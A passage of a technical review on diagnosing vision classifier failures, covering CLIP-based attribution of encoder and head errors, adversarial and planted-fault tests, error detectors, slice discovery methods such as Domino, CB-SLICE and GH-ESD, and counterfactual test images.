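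With only eight encoder errors, a difference of 0.25 can come from two photographs. Small groups also produce larger differences by chance. If both groups of errors were random samples of ordinary trucks, the mean difference would be roughly √(14/8) ≈ 1.3 times as large for the group of eight as for the group of 14. The actual ratio was 0.115/0.077 ≈ 1.5, so chance could account for much of the gap.

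The heatmaps are not an independent check of the rule either. An encoder error is by definition an image whose mapped embedding is closer to another class than to "truck", so that embedding's similarities to the concepts associated with trucks are likely to be abnormal too.

### Planted faults

For a better check, Hu and colleagues damaged the network in known places by replacing some of its weights with random numbers. The table includes only images that CLIP classified correctly.

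| Location of the damage | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3, inside the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The rule attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder when the damage was spread throughout it, and 98% to the head when the head was damaged. But these were easy cases, since a real fault usually leaves most predictions intact. Both damaged networks got about 95% of the usable images wrong, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

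Residual block 3 is one of the four groups of layers that make up most of the encoder. When only this block was damaged, the rule attributed 72% of the errors to the undamaged head. The team then moved the boundary between the encoder and the head so that block 3 counted as part of the head. Errors attributed to the encoder fell from 1,183 to 438, as expected with the damage now on the head's side. However, the rule attributed most errors to the head wherever the team placed the boundary, so the method did not identify the damaged block.

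One explanation is that the rule tests whether the right label can still be recovered from the embedding, not where the damage occurred. Damage to block 3 may have distorted the embeddings enough to mislead the original head while preserving the information needed for CLIP's captions. A new head might then correct many of these errors even though the fault is in the encoder, so the label "head error" would suggest a reasonable repair but misidentify the cause.

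### Adversarial images

Hu and colleagues applied the same rule to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network fail. They made these images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, and keeps the total change within a limit. In the l-infinity version, every colour value could change by up to 8/255 of its full range. The ResNet18 then got every test image wrong, and the rule attributed 93.27% of the errors to the encoder.

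This makes sense because the attack alters only the photograph and leaves the head's weights the same, so a wrong answer requires a change in the embedding. The result also shows that this change usually causes errors with CLIP's captions as well as with the network's own head.

The heatmaps also show which predicates the attack affects. Most of the relevant predicates for trucks changed, including wheels > tail and metallic > long-snout, but rectangular > horns and long > ears remained almost as common as before.

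In the l2 version, the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). Hu and colleagues used the same number, 8/255, but here it sets a much stricter limit. The attack could change one colour value by 8/255, or thousands of values by far smaller amounts. The network kept an accuracy of 96.3%, and they describe it as robust to this attack, but the high accuracy is weak evidence of robustness because the allowed changes were so small.

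### Detecting errors while the classifier is in use

Once a classifier is in use, nobody has the correct labels, so the rule for encoder and head errors no longer applies. Hu and colleagues propose a detector that uses heatmaps instead. For each class, they prepare one summary heatmap from images the network correctly assigned to that class and another from images it wrongly assigned to it. They set a cell in a summary to 1 if its predicate is true of at least 60% of the images, and to 0 otherwise.

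When the network labels a new image "truck", the detector compares the image's heatmap with both truck heatmaps. The measure of similarity is intersection over union:

IoU = cells that are 1 in both heatmaps / cells that are 1 in at least one

If the new heatmap is more similar to the summary heatmap from the errors, the detector flags the image. The team used 75% of the test images to build the summary heatmaps and the rest to evaluate the detector. They chose the 60% threshold because it gave the highest detection accuracy. If they chose it using the evaluation images, the results look better than they should.

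The introduction to their paper claims a detection accuracy of about 80% both for adversarial images and for ordinary misclassifications. The results table doesn't support this for misclassifications. Its "total" row says that the detector caught 16.3% of the misclassified images and correctly passed 95.1% of the others. The individual classes have very different figures, including these:

| Label | Misclassifications caught | Correct classifications passed |
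|---|---|---|
| Bird | 100% | 96.1% |
| Truck | 80% | 61.0% |
| Ship | 50% | 42.7% |
| Equine | 50% | 7.7% |

The detector caught at least 50% of the misclassifications for every label, so no weighted average of the ten rates can be 16.3%. The 95.1% is also hard to explain, since only birds have a higher rate. The simple averages over the ten labels, 74% caught and 72% passed, are closer to the claim. But a quarter of the 163 errors is only about 41 images, or four per class, so a rate of 100% could come from one or two photographs.

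If the classifier made 33 errors on 1,000 new images, the same error rate as on the test set, most of the detector's warnings would be false alarms under both sets of figures.

| Detection rates used | Errors caught (of 33) | Correct images flagged (of 967) | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages over the labels | 24 | 269 | 8% |
| "Total" row | 5 | 47 | 10% |

Overall results were better for adversarial images. The detector caught 68% of the images altered by the l-infinity PGD attack and accepted 79% of unaltered images. It caught only 9.7% of the images altered by the l2 attack, but missing them did little harm because the network still classified nearly all images from that attack correctly.

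Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could catch misclassifications, but say that running it on every image takes too much computation. On RIVAL10, CLIP would do much better than the heatmaps. It mislabels only about 60 test images, including 18 that the ResNet18 also mislabels. Flagging every disagreement between the two models would catch at least 145 of the ResNet18's 163 errors (89%), with about 40 false alarms.

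A simpler option needs only the map. Flagging images whose mapped embedding gets a different label from the network's prediction would catch all 84 head errors, 52% of the total.

The team did not compare the heatmaps with the simplest warning sign, low confidence in the network's own output. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues included this comparison when they tested a related method, CAFD. It maps a network's embeddings into CLIP's space, finds the ten concepts most similar to each image, and looks up a failure ratio for each concept:

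failure ratio = wrongly classified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

A simple classifier combines these ratios with the network's confidence and the labels of similar training images. It then ranks new images by how likely they are to reveal a fault.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested CAFD on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, assuming that people could check only 5% of the test images. CAFD's selection covered 73% of the estimated faults. Selecting images by confidence score alone covered 59%, and a method based on similar training images covered 71%. Concepts may help, but CAFD combines them with other evidence, and the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. They also report that CAFD did not improve when they added the similarities between images and concepts, the same quantities that a semantic heatmap compares.

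### Reliance on CLIP and the map

CLIP was a good reference for checking the ResNet18 because it was more accurate on RIVAL10 (98.79%), but it would work poorly in other settings. Hu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 14.8% when they changed the brightness of the images, so the rule would be of little use for diagnosing errors caused by lighting. Tumour detection would be similarly difficult, because Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at it.

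The rule also excludes errors that CLIP makes, which account for 18 of the 163 in this case. If CLIP relied on the background as the bird classifier does, the rule would exclude the images of gulls in forests that reveal the fault.

The map also introduces errors. It had an R² of 0.786, so it missed about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. If it distorts a good embedding enough to change the label, the rule attributes the error to the encoder. The test with planted faults shows that this happens. Damaging the head leaves the encoder's embeddings unchanged, but the number of errors attributed to the encoder rose from 61 to 101. The original network must have classified at least 40 of those 101 images correctly, so their embeddings were good enough for the original head.

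Such images made up only about 1% of the test set, whereas the rule attributed 42% of the original network's usable errors to the encoder. The attribution is therefore somewhat informative, but not reliable enough to determine the cause of an individual error.

Hu and colleagues tested only one network on one dataset, RIVAL10, and acknowledge that the results may not generalise. RIVAL10 is unusually convenient because its everyday classes suit CLIP and it comes with a list of relevant concepts. That list covers objects but not backgrounds, so a heatmap for the bird classifier would need additional concepts such as "water" and "forest". Hu and colleagues left repair for future work, so nobody has checked how many of the 84 head errors would disappear after retraining only the head.

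## How are groups of failing images found and described?

Hu and colleagues compared misclassified trucks with correctly classified ones. This works best if the mistakes have a common cause, but 28 trucks could be misclassified for a dozen unrelated reasons. Slice discovery methods first search a classifier's results for groups of related failures, then describe in words what the images in each group share.

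### What counts as a failing group

*Domino* defines the task for a trained classifier and a set of labelled images. The classifier underperforms on a slice if

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε

where ε is a margin, 10 percentage points in the experiments. The method receives the images, their labels and the classifier's predictions, but no list of attributes such as backgrounds. It has to return groups of images, and it succeeds if every real slice has a matching group that consists largely of images from that slice.

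*Domino* surveys known failures and identifies three common causes. A slice may be rare in the training set, such as photographs taken at night. It may break a correlation, such as waterbirds on land. Or its training labels may be unreliable, for example because annotators disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

### Clustering images by content and by error

Images with similar content will not necessarily fail together, and images that fail together may have nothing else in common. *Domino* therefore uses both kinds of information:

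1. CLIP embeds every image. For chest X-rays, which CLIP is likely to represent poorly, the team trained similar models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.
2. A mixture model sorts the images into 25 clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels, and a typical mix of predicted labels.
3. The method keeps the clusters whose true and predicted labels differ most.
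4. It retrieves a phrase that describes each one.

In step 2, the fit of an image to a cluster is

fit = P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × P(true label | cluster)^γ × P(predicted label | cluster)^γ

Training adjusts the clusters so that the images fit them as well as possible overall. The exponent γ sets how much the labels count compared with the content. In an invented example, the classifier has labelled a gull in a forest "landbird". Cluster A contains waterbirds in woodland, half of which the classifier labels "landbird". Cluster B contains waterbirds, 90% of which it labels "landbird". The gull's embedding fits A twice as well as B, and everything else is equal.

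| γ | Relative fit to A | Relative fit to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |

The experiments used γ = 10, which puts the gull in cluster B with the other errors. A high γ makes the clusters more likely to contain errors, but the images in each cluster may have less in common.

Step 3 compares totals, so it can miss a cluster in which opposite mistakes cancel out. If half of a cluster is waterbirds classified as landbirds and the other half is landbirds classified as waterbirds, the true and predicted labels have the same proportions even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes this less likely by starting each cluster with images that nearly all have the same true label and the same predicted label.

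### Finding words for a group

For everyday photographs, *Domino* chooses from phrases such as "a photo of [word]", with the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. Comparing these with the average image in a cluster of waterbirds would mostly return "bird". Domino first subtracts the average image of the most common class in the cluster:

score(phrase) = phrase embedding · (cluster average − class average)

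Suppose an embedding has one number for "bird" and one for "forest". Subtracting the waterbird average, (0.8, 0.1), from the cluster average, (0.8, 0.6), leaves (0, 0.5), so "forest" ranks first instead of "bird". The subtraction also cancels whatever all image embeddings have in common, so a constant gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings doesn't affect the ranking.

A fixed list of phrases limits what the method can describe. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, avoid the list with a method called Bias-to-Text. A captioning model writes a description of every misclassified image in a class, and a keyword extractor picks out the common terms. CLIP then checks each keyword:

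score(keyword) = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

For waterbirds, "bird" and "species" score close to zero because they fit both sets. "Bamboo" scores well above zero and is more specific than "land", the dataset's label for the background. The keywords describe the images that fail, so the shortcut is usually the opposite of what they describe. For example, the keyword "forest" for failing waterbird images suggests that the classifier relies on water.

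On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that a classifier labelled ants as bees in pictures described with the word "flower". In photographs from low-income households, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", because the wardrobes often stood in dark places. Their method also found images that annotators had mislabelled, including bees labelled as flies.

The researchers support the score with a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on images that match the keyword. But both quantities measure how well similarity to the keyword separates wrong answers from right ones, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. Neither quantity shows that the flowers caused the mistakes, because the ants might also have been smaller or blurred in those pictures.

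Captions also rarely mention what is missing from a picture. *LADDER* (2024) defines a slice as the images of a class that lack some attribute and whose error rate is much higher than that of the whole class. This suits the X-ray classifier that relies on drains to recognise collapsed lungs, because a caption would probably not mention that a drain is missing. *LADDER* reports more accurate slices than earlier methods, especially on medical images.

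### Domino's results on 1,235 known slices

*Domino* measures how often slice discovery works, using 1,235 test cases with known answers. It alters existing datasets to produce rare, correlated or mislabelled groups, trains a classifier on each, and keeps the cases in which the classifier does at least 10 points worse on the chosen group. Most of the cases use everyday photographs, and the others use chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity.

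The main measure, precision-at-10, is the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the real slice. Domino accurately identified 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure. The right name was among its top ten phrases in roughly half of cases.

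So Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, in tests where a slice was certain to exist. On correlation slices in everyday photographs, its mixture model was also less accurate than a simple baseline that groups images by their true and predicted labels. The baseline would probably do better on the bird classifier too, because most landbirds that the classifier labels "waterbird" are on water, so those two labels already pick out the right images. On rare and mislabelled groups, Domino's precision was about twice that of the next-best method.

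Language did not always improve the clustering. With trained classifiers and everyday photographs, CLIP's embeddings were no better than those of a good image-only model. Both were nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own embeddings, which may omit properties the classifier never learned to use. The team did not test whether people can act on the descriptions, but a later user study did.

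### Testing a classifier with sentences

All these methods need images that the classifier gets wrong. If the test set contains no gulls in forests, no clustering method will find that group. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* by testing the classifier on sentences. Their method, DrML, works on classifiers that use CLIP's image encoder. The classifier's head is trained on image embeddings, but it can also process the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of a gull in a forest", because CLIP's text embeddings have the same number of coordinates.

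It is surprising that this gives sensible answers, since CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between them is roughly a constant vector g, so an image embedding x and the embedding y of its caption are related by x ≈ y + g. For a linear head with weights w,

w · x ≈ w · y + w · g

If w is at right angles to g, the last term is zero and the image and its caption get the same score. Training tends to produce such weights because every image has nearly the same value in the direction of g. That direction therefore can't help separate the classes, and a penalty on large weights pushes the weight there towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a linear head trained with a squared-error loss, under idealised assumptions about the gap.

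Real embeddings only approximate those assumptions. On a collection of captioned photographs, the gaps for whole classes had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to their mean direction, compared with 0.70 for individual pairs. This favours testing many sentences and averaging the results. In a test with 80 kinds of object, a linear head had a macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, of 67.9% on photographs and 54.3% on their captions. Mean-centring the image and text embeddings raised the score on captions to 61.7%.

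To look for slices, an engineer lists attributes such as species and places, and a program combines them into sentences. The average probability that the head gives to the right label predicts its accuracy on real images of the same kind. The table shows four groups from Waterbirds and four from a set of coloured shapes. The training images for the shapes contained only orange triangles and green squares.

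| Group | Predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions from text are very close for birds, and they correctly pick out green triangles and orange squares as the worst shapes. But the predicted failures on pink and red triangles are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as correctly identified because the training set had none, even though the classifier recognised almost all of them. Across all the groups they tested, the correlation between text and image performance was 0.68 for birds, 0.72 for faces and 0.79 for shapes. Correlations this high are enough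 to decide which photographs to collect, but an engineer would still need the photographs to confirm a fault.

### Which attributes influence the prediction?

DrML also estimates how much each attribute changes the probability of a class. The effect of "ocean" may depend on what else the sentence mentions, so Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, an average over all combinations of the other attributes:

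influence of a on class c = Σ_F [|F|! (|A| − |F| − 1)! / |A|!] × (p_c(F with a) − p_c(F))

A is the full set of attributes, F is a combination of attributes that excludes a, and p_c is the average probability of the class for sentences with those attributes. The exclamation marks are factorials, and the fraction in brackets is the weight for each combination.

Suppose there are only two attributes, "ocean" and "gull". The probability of "waterbird" is 0.4 with neither, 0.8 with "ocean", 0.7 with "gull" and 0.9 with both. "Ocean" raises the probability by 0.4 on its own and by 0.2 when "gull" is present. Each case has a weight of one half, so the influence of "ocean" is 0.3.

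The real classifier gave almost the same figure, 0.31. "Natural lake" had an influence of 0.07, "broadleaf forest" −0.15 and "bamboo forest" −0.19. These values show the fault directly and are easy to obtain, because changing one word leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, whereas two photographs usually differ in many ways. However, the method can only test attributes on the list, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that texture and orientation are hard to put into words.

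### Correcting the classifier with text

If sentences can replace images for testing, they may also be able to replace them for training. Zhang and colleagues generate many sentences about the failing groups, such as waterbirds on land, and continue to train the head on the embeddings of these sentences. They compare the results with two other repairs, Group DRO and JTT. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, needs a group label for every training image. JTT ("just train twice") trains a second classifier with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

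| Group | Original | Trained further on text | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

The method improves accuracy on the worst group by an impressive 23 points without any new photographs, and accuracy on the other groups barely falls. Zhang and colleagues also say that it outperforms JTT and does about as well as group DRO. This is true for landbirds on water, but on the worst group JTT is slightly better and group DRO is 18 points better. After the correction, the classifier still misclassifies nearly half of the waterbirds on land.

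The correction had little effect on a classifier that predicts sex from photographs of faces. Its training set had few photographs of Black people, and its accuracy for that group rose from 90.0% to 90.8%. The classifier had less room to improve, and DrML had found no attribute with a large influence on its predictions.

### Grouping errors by concept predictions

Domino and Bias-to-Text describe failing images using words from CLIP or a captioning model, but the classifier may have computed something quite different from what those words describe. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a different kind of classifier.

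A concept bottleneck model predicts a class in two stages. A concept encoder estimates the probability that each concept on a list, such as "black bill" or "lake", is present in the image. A label predictor then chooses the class using only those estimates. Training requires images with concept labels, which people or another model must supply. An engineer can change a concept's value by hand and see the effect on the prediction.

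CB-SLICE uses such changes to find the concepts that matter most for the errors. For concept i, the expected change in the target prediction is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × KL(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × KL(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, and ŷ is the original set of class probabilities. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

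KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

It is zero if the two are the same. The formula therefore sets the concept to 0 and then to 1, measures how much the prediction changes each time, and weights the two results by the probability the encoder assigns to each value.

Suppose the encoder gives "lake" a probability of 0.8. In these experiments, the label predictor receives concepts rounded to 0 or 1, so it treats the lake as present and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8. Setting "lake" to 1 therefore changes nothing, but setting it to 0 reduces the probability of "waterbird" to 0.2, a divergence of 0.83. The score multiplies this divergence by the encoder's 0.2 probability that the lake is absent, giving 0.2 × 0.83 ≈ 0.17.

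If the encoder had given the lake a probability of 99%, the score would have been only 0.01 × 0.83 ≈ 0.008. The change would affect the prediction just as much, but the formula would weight it by a probability of only 1%. This is a weakness for debugging, because a concept that the encoder gets wrong with high confidence receives a low score. Averaging over many errors helps only if the encoder is less confident on some of them.

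Konforti and colleagues average the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keep the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. They then cluster the misclassified images by the logits of these concepts, ln(ĉ/(1 − ĉ)). On this scale, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 become 0.4 and 4.6, so the clusters can separate a guess from near-certainty. Like Domino, they use a mixture model, but they add two terms to its training objective:

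loss = poor fit to the clusters + λ × (error in predicting true concepts + error in predicting the encoder's concepts)

Two small classifiers make these predictions from an image's cluster membership alone. The loss is low only if the images in a cluster share both their real properties and the properties the encoder assigns them. A typical cluster might contain small landbirds that the encoder identifies as medium-sized.

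The method names a cluster by applying the same formula with cluster membership in place of the class probabilities. The concepts that would move an image out of the cluster become the cluster's keywords. Each keyword comes with the encoder's prediction (present or absent) and whether that prediction was correct, which is more informative than a word such as "forest" alone.

### CB-SLICE's benchmark results

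Konforti and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and MNIST-Sum, four datasets with known failing groups. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. In MetaShift, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the team deliberately made two pairs of digits hard. The table shows results for concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together. The first figure in each cell is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole discovered group that belongs to the real failing group.

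| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.10 / 0.09 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

HiBug2 searches combinations of attributes, and Spotlight looks for regions of the embedding space with many errors. GEORGE, which clusters the images of each class separately, had a precision of 0.84 on MetaShift but only 0.18 on Waterbirds.

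CB-SLICE's lead over Domino comes partly from clustering only misclassified images, while Domino has to separate them from thousands of correctly classified ones. The group sizes and accuracies in *CB-SLICE* imply that the Waterbirds model made about 95 errors on the validation images. The two known groups contain 46 of those errors but only 5% of all the images. Sorting the errors by true class alone gives 38 landbirds, 79% of them on water, and 57 waterbirds, 28% of them on land. These two shares average 0.54, more than twice Domino's 0.24. CB-SLICE's 0.76 is still clearly better than 0.54, but the gap is smaller than its lead over Domino in the table.

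CB-SLICE also returned more groups than Domino on this dataset, ten compared with four. The evaluation matches each real slice with the group that fits it best, so having more groups gives a method more chances of a good match.

### Do systematic errors always start with a wrong concept?

Konforti and colleagues base their method on the claim that in a concept bottleneck model, "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions". This follows only if the label predictor always gives the right answer when the concepts are right, and their results include cases where it doesn't.

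In MNIST-Sum, the pair (2, 2) was rare in training. For one group of these images, the encoder recognised both digits correctly, but the label predictor gave the sum as 5. A pair of ones was nearly always red in training, and the model failed in the same way when the digits weren't red. Accuracy was 0% on both groups. As the paper says, such slices are a useful sign of rare combinations, but they contradict the premise. CB-SLICE can find them because it clusters images by shared patterns of concepts, whether or not the encoder predicted those concepts correctly.

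An engineer could find where errors come from by replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Errors that disappear came from the concept encoder, and the rest came from the label predictor or from a list of concepts that doesn't contain enough information.

A missing concept is harder to deal with. If two birds of different classes have identical values for every listed concept, no label predictor can get both right. If the birds differ in the shape of their feet, for example, and the list doesn't mention feet, CB-SLICE would still return keywords for the resulting errors, but only from the concepts it has. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a complete and accurate list.

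Even a correct keyword may not explain why a model fails. In one Waterbirds slice, the encoder wrongly judged landbirds to be medium-sized, and 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized are waterbirds. The team argues that the wrong size explains the model's errors better than the background does, since the model classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. But the concept encoder is itself an ordinary deep network, so it may have overestimated the birds' size because of the lake, and the list of concepts can't show whether it did.

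The method also requires a concept bottleneck model, which most vision classifiers are not. An engineer who trains one for diagnosis is studying a different model, which may have different faults. In *CB-SLICE*, an ordinary network classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 63.6% and 47.7% for the two concept models. For cats outdoors, the figures were 68%, 38% and 56%. A slice where the concept model fails gives the engineer reason to suspect that the ordinary network fails there too, which they can check by measuring its accuracy on the same images.

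### Failing objects instead of failing images

In object detection, a model has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. In a street scene with 20 cars, the detector may miss only one, which is behind a tree. Labelling the whole picture as an error hides the pattern of failure, because the picture also contains the 19 cars that the detector found. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses individual objects, including missed objects and false detections.

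The method starts with written hypotheses about what might go wrong. A language model receives a description of the task and suggests difficult conditions, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. A whole phrase, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", can express relationships that are lost in a list of tags like "bicycle" and "occluded".

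The VLM then looks at a marked region and answers whether it matches a hypothesis. The method reads the raw scores for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

match = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as regions match it more closely. The method takes the regions with a match score above 0.5, sorts them by score, moves a window along them, and fits a line of error against match score inside each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend.

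The test is meant to filter out the VLM's mistakes, but it can also reject a real slice. If a detector misses 60% of bicycles at night whether the match is 0.6 or 0.95, the slope is zero and the test rejects the slice. Choosing the steepest window can also lead the test to accept a false slice, because chance can produce one steep section in a noisy set. A stricter version based on rank correlation, with a correction for testing many hypotheses, gave nearly the same results, so chance is probably not the main reason for the method's success.

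To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, where a model outlines objects pixel by pixel. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Used alone, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62 and those from the images reached 0.21. The two sets overlapped little and worked better together.

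GH-ESD also gave people only 102 hypotheses to read, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 attribute combinations. An automatic judge rated 74% of the hypotheses and 36% of the combinations as relevant to a known slice. The judge was the same language model that had helped write the hypotheses, which may have biased the ratings in their favour. The benchmark is also simpler than real use because the team replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for objects outside the 42 slices, which removed unrelated errors that could distort a method's results.

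In a repair test, the team gave more weight in training to images similar to those in the slice of bicycles partly hidden by people. The detector's average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle images. The comparison doesn't include the same reweighting with randomly chosen images, so the choice of slice may not account for all of the gain.

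### Why the same method gets different scores

*GH-ESD* also compares methods on ordinary image classification, and some of its figures differ greatly from those in *CB-SLICE*. On Waterbirds, Domino's precision-at-10 is 1.00 in one paper and 0.53 in the other, which tested it on an ordinary network.

The choice of validation images may explain much of this. The official Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds. Konforti and colleagues replaced it with one that has the same imbalance as the training set, so only 44 of its 3,696 images show waterbirds on land. Finding ten of these is much harder than finding ten in a balanced set. The imbalanced set is also closer to what an engineer would face, since nobody can balance a dataset by an attribute they haven't discovered.

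Precision-at-10 is also generous because it covers only ten images from each matched group and uses the known answer to choose that group. A method that returns one correct group and 200 meaningless ones can get a perfect score, although an engineer would have to go through all 201.

Waterbirds may also have become too easy a test to separate good methods from mediocre ones. In the *GH-ESD* comparison, four methods score 1.00 on it, while Bias-to-Text and LADDER score 0.92 and 0.86. On NICO++, a dataset with many kinds of object and background, Domino drops to 0.27 when the correlation is strongest, while LADDER scores 0.54 and GH-ESD 0.69. Accuracy after repair separates the methods even less. When the GH-ESD team used the slices to retrain Waterbirds classifiers, worst-group accuracy was between 88.9% and 90.4% for all four methods tested, and the differences between methods were about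 as large as the variation between runs.

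## Can generated images test a suspected cause?

Slice discovery can link a classifier's errors on images of ants to the presence of flowers, but it can't show that the flowers cause the errors. Existing photographs often can't show this either, because several features tend to occur together.

Suppose every duck in a collection is on water and every sparrow is on grass. One classifier relies on the bill and another on the background. The table gives invented probabilities for "waterbird".

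| Image | Classifier that uses the bill | Classifier that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sparrow on grass | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Duck on grass | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sparrow on water | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The collection contains only the first two kinds of image, and the classifiers give the same answers for both. Adding more photographs of these kinds would not reveal a difference between the classifiers, but testing them on a single image of a duck on grass would. If only the background changes, any change in the probability comes from the background. Researchers call the altered image a counterfactual because it lets them see what the network would have predicted if one thing had been different.

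### Blurring one part of a photograph

*Multi-Modal Counterfactual Explanations for Image Classification* (Dams, Hinns and Martens, 2023) describes a simple way to make counterfactuals. A segmentation model divides a photograph into named parts, such as "bird" and "water". A program then blurs each part in turn and reruns the classifier. If the label changes, the program keeps the blurred image and writes a sentence describing the change. For a gull on a lake, the sentence might be "Blurring the water changes the prediction from waterbird to landbird."

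Sometimes blurring any single part leaves the label unchanged. If the bill and the lake are each enough for "waterbird", the label stays the same when only one is blurred. The program therefore also tries blurring combinations of parts. There can be many combinations (1,023 for ten parts), so it uses a search procedure.

Because the parts are named, engineers can combine results from many photographs. A frequency table records each part's name and position, the objects around it, and the label before and after blurring. If "water" appears in most of the rows for waterbirds, the engineer can treat water as a suspected cause for the whole class. Dams and colleagues published the method as a one-page abstract without numerical results, so its accuracy is hard to judge.

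Blurring a lake can weaken the evidence from it but can't replace the lake with a forest. The blurred lake is also still blue, so a network that relies on the colour may give the same answer.

### Drawing new test images from captions

Text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written description, can supply the missing combinations. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used one to test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

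1. The generator draws many images of a class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier's failure rate on these is the baseline.
2. A captioning model describes the images that the classifier gets wrong.
3. The generator draws new images from those captions. If the classifier fails on them more often than the baseline, the caption describes a weakness.
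4. The program tests the caption's sentences separately and drops adjectives, to find a shorter description that still produces failures.

Bias-to-Text also captions misclassified images, but it scores its keywords on the images it already has, while here a description has to predict failures on new images. The table shows results for three classes, with failure rates that exclude confusions between closely related classes.

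| Class and added words | All failures | Particular mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee: 0.0014% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | Bee: 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 1.73% |

Wiles and colleagues report that the classifier is 3,721 times as likely to mistake a crayfish for a fence when the crayfish is in a net. The ratio is so large mainly because the mistake is very rare for plain crayfish. They had to generate 4.3 million plain crayfish images to find 20 that the classifier called a fence. It gave that label to fewer than 2% of the images of crayfish in nets.

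The absolute failure rates on generated images are also a poor guide to real use. On ImageNet's test photographs, the classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. Wiles and colleagues suggest that generated images are more typical of their class than real ones. Comparing the rates for two sets of generated images is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

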